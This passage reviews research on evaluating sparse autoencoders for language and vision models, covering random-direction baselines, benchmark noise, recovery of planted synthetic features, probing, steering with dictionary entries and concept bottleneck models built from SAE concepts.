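Random concept projections can be as accurate as named ones. Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea to SAEs by preventing part of each SAE from learning. They made three baselines:

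- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions stay at random values, but the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that the encoder reads stay random, but the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each dictionary direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures. The first was explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. In the interpretability test, which was much like the one Stammer and colleagues ran on their concept names, a language model used an entry's description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the entry. For probing, they picked the entry that best separated two groups of texts and trained a classifier on it alone. Guessing would score about 0.5 on both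 the interpretability and probing tests.

The fourth measure was editing. For example, the researchers swapped some entries between the codes for "Paris" and "Tokyo" so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changed and how often the other facts stayed the same.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma-2-2B:

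| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. They conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs.

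But the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The frozen decoder does well on probing but scores only 0.554 on editing, where an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 because it would leave all the other facts unchanged. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but does worse on probing. Across two SAE designs, three layers and five baseline versions, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and it was better in all 30 on explained variance.

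The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because its entries can move partway toward real features. Suppose r is an entry's starting direction and f is a real feature perpendicular to it. The entry can move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start would almost never put an entry within the permitted distance of a given feature, but the entry could still partly align with it. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the cosine with a perpendicular feature to 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

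The dictionary with a frozen decoder can still learn, because its encoder is trained. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on the code the encoder produces, so the directions the encoder learns could explain the good results on both. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

The study shows that these measures are poor evidence that a dictionary's directions are the host's own features. Nearly random directions can score 0.69 on probing, so a trained SAE's 0.72 is little evidence of what training found. But a test that barely separates the two can't show that trained SAEs have failed either. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a rejection of SAEs. They did not test transcoders.

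Some of the measures are also noisy. Chanin ran the tests in SAEBench, a standard suite for comparing SAEs, five times each on the same SAE. On the suite's single-entry probing test, scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. This threshold is only a rough guide here, because it comes from another SAE and Korznikov's group averaged over three training runs.

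Two other SAEBench tests, which remove entries and measure the effect on probes, failed more basic checks. At some settings, their scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On one of them, spurious correlation removal, an SAE that Chanin built from the true features of synthetic data scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

On synthetic data, researchers know the true features, so they can check whether an SAE finds them. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active entries.

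When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU uses a learned threshold for each dictionary entry, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of different sizes. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any dictionary entry.

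In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about 6% of activations and others in only 1 of 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. Because most features are rarely active, an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the dictionary, which is a serious weakness for anyone looking for a rare feature.

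The synthetic data leave out correlations between features, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that including them would only make recovery harder. But their data may be harder than a real network's in one respect, because 20 random directions in 100 dimensions interfere with one another more than 160 random directions in 2,304 dimensions do.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also finds that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features. It uses a larger synthetic test with correlations and hierarchies among the features. When Korznikov's group ran its four designs on this test, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest dictionary entry was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK, depending on k, and 0.31 to 0.50 for the others.

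On Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, partly random TopK SAEs came close to fully trained ones, as partly random versions of the other designs had. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success was an artifact of the synthetic setup. This doesn't follow, because the comparison relies on the same measures that they say can't establish whether an SAE has learned real features. A fully trained TopK SAE might recover real features well and still score only slightly higher than a partly random one.

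Chanin's synthetic tests suggest that probing is still somewhat informative. Across 35 trained SAEs and a few controls, the accuracy of a single-entry probe had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the dictionary matched the true features. With 16 entries, probes exceeded 99% accuracy on single features for nearly every trained SAE, even though the SAEs' average match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore help detect a bad SAE, but high accuracy doesn't confirm that an SAE has found the right directions.

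### Do sparse codes make better probes?

A sparse code can't contain more information than the activation it comes from. It could still help a probe if its entries correspond to useful properties, because the probe would then have less to learn from a few labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets. As Chanin reports, probes on SAE codes did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations when labels were scarce or wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. A Google DeepMind team found a similar result on a safety-related task, and announced in the title of its 2025 progress report that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

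Noroozi and colleagues write that improved SAEs, including their own, have since answered these objections. The first of their two changes, called shaping, takes the activation before it enters the SAE and removes directions that have little effect on later layers. They average the derivatives of the last layer's activations with respect to the current layer's over 1,000 prompts, then keep the 1,536 directions, out of 2,304, with the largest average effect.

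Their second change is to how a TopK SAE selects entries. In the usual design, an encoder direction can have any length, and each entry has its own constant. A direction of length 3 with a cosine of 0.4 to the activation can therefore score higher than a direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9. Noroozi and colleagues' version, which they call a matched filter SAE, first applies a learned linear map and shift to the activation, then compares the result with dictionary directions that all have length 1. It rebuilds the mapped activation from the same directions, and a second linear map returns it to the host's space.

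On SAEBench's probing tasks, the new SAEs outperformed the existing ones at every sparsity level in the main comparison. They also outperformed the host's activations when the probe could use only a few numbers. Shaping helped by itself, but added little when combined with the new SAE.

The improvement on the 113 datasets was marginal, and with a larger dictionary, an existing Matryoshka SAE did better at one of the two layers. Chanin's audit is a reason to give this result more weight, because it found that the version with 113 datasets was the most reliable test in the suite. With single-entry probes, that version could reliably detect differences as small as 0.004, compared with 0.035 for the smaller version.

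The evidence is also too narrow to settle Kantamneni's objections. Noroozi and colleagues used the 113 datasets only in the standard setting and did not test scarce labels, wrong labels, or a shift in the test data. Limiting a probe to a few units of the activation also puts the host at a disadvantage it would not have if the probe used the full activation.

Without any SAE, dropping the 768 low-effect directions that shaping removes left 92% to 95% of the loss recovered. With the shaped SAE spliced in, 89% to 94% was recovered, and adding the dropped directions back raised this to 99%. These directions therefore matter to the host's performance, even though each has a small effect on average.

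### Steering with dictionary entries

An SAE can also be used to make a language model write about a chosen topic, by raising the matching entry. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of doing this. A language model rates each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a text that leaves out the concept scores 0 however good it is otherwise.

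Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than the other methods. SAEs also did worse than the direction used in mean projection, which is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

Several researchers replied that the problem was the choice of entries. An entry can respond reliably to a topic in the input without making the model write about that topic. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed an output score that helps identify entries suitable for steering.

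Jørgensen and Hansen used this score in a method that matches entries to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They counted an entry as detecting a tag in a post if it was active on a large enough share of the post's tokens, then measured how well these detections agreed with the users' tags. They discarded tags with few posts and entries with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. To steer, they set the chosen entry to a fixed value at every token and added the reconstruction error back. They tuned this value for each entry, whereas AxBench used one value for all entries.

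On Gemma-2-9B, SAE steering with tags from several forums scored about the same as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights for each concept. Prompting scored higher than both.

The LoRA score isn't directly comparable because it comes from AxBench's original concepts, not Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also improved with the tags, possibly because the model understands these simpler labels better, so LoRA might have improved too. The method keeps only concepts that have a good match in the dictionary, so a particular concept someone needs to steer toward may be missing.

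The choice of entries seems to matter, since the entries selected by this method steered better than random ones even when both kept their old labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the benefit came from matching entries to tags.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for practical use, but they see it as a way to check an entry's name. If raising an entry called "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the name describes the entry's effect as well as the texts that activate it. Because the host stays frozen, this check applies to the original network, unlike edits to a Concept Layer.

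### Building a concept bottleneck from an SAE

Peng and colleagues (2026), in a position paper that Noroozi and colleagues cite, argue that SAEs are mainly useful for discovering concepts. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) use one this way in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. Their Mechanistic CBM takes its list of concepts from an SAE trained on an image classifier, then trains a separate bottleneck to detect them.

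The dictionary has at most four times as many entries as the activation has dimensions. Rarely active entries are removed, as long as the share of loss recovered falls by no more than about 1%. GPT-4.1 then names each remaining entry from ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't. It is told not to use class names, and entries with almost identical names are merged into one concept.

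De Santis and colleagues train a new layer as the bottleneck rather than using the SAE's own code, because a name is only a hypothesis about what an entry detects. For each concept, GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images as showing it or not, and the new layer learns to predict these labels from the frozen host's activations. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the class from the concept scores. Naming and labeling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used for ImageNet.

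For a fair comparison, the methods are matched on how many concepts it takes to account for 95% of the total contribution to a class score. If five concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three reach only 90%, so the count is four. The table shows accuracy when this count averages five.

| Accuracy (%) | CUB, birds | ISIC2018, skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
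| Label-free concept bottleneck | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |
| Code of an SAE on CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 48.12 | 43.92 | 60.23 |
| Concepts from a language model, labels from Grounding DINO | 69.12 | 64.55 | – |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |

The Mechanistic CBM did best on every dataset, which supports the idea that concepts taken from the host are easier to predict from its activations. But the methods also differ in other ways. The SAE on CLIP decomposes the activations of a different host, and GPT-4.1 may label images better than Grounding DINO, as De Santis and colleagues acknowledge for concept detection.

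The new layer detected its concepts well, ranking an image with a concept above one without it 90% of the time on average for bird photographs and 81% for skin lesions. However, among the images that activated an entry, GPT-4.1 labeled only those that activated it most, so these tests contain few borderline cases. GPT-4.1 also received the entry's 25 most activating images while labeling, so it may have labeled some images by their resemblance to these examples instead of by the concept's name.

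The concepts can still help find mistakes. The model misclassified one skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting this score to zero corrected the new classifier's answer.

De Santis and colleagues measured leakage by repeating the bird experiment with random words in place of the concepts. The real concepts gave better accuracy than the random words when each decision used three to five, but about the same accuracy when each used ten or more.
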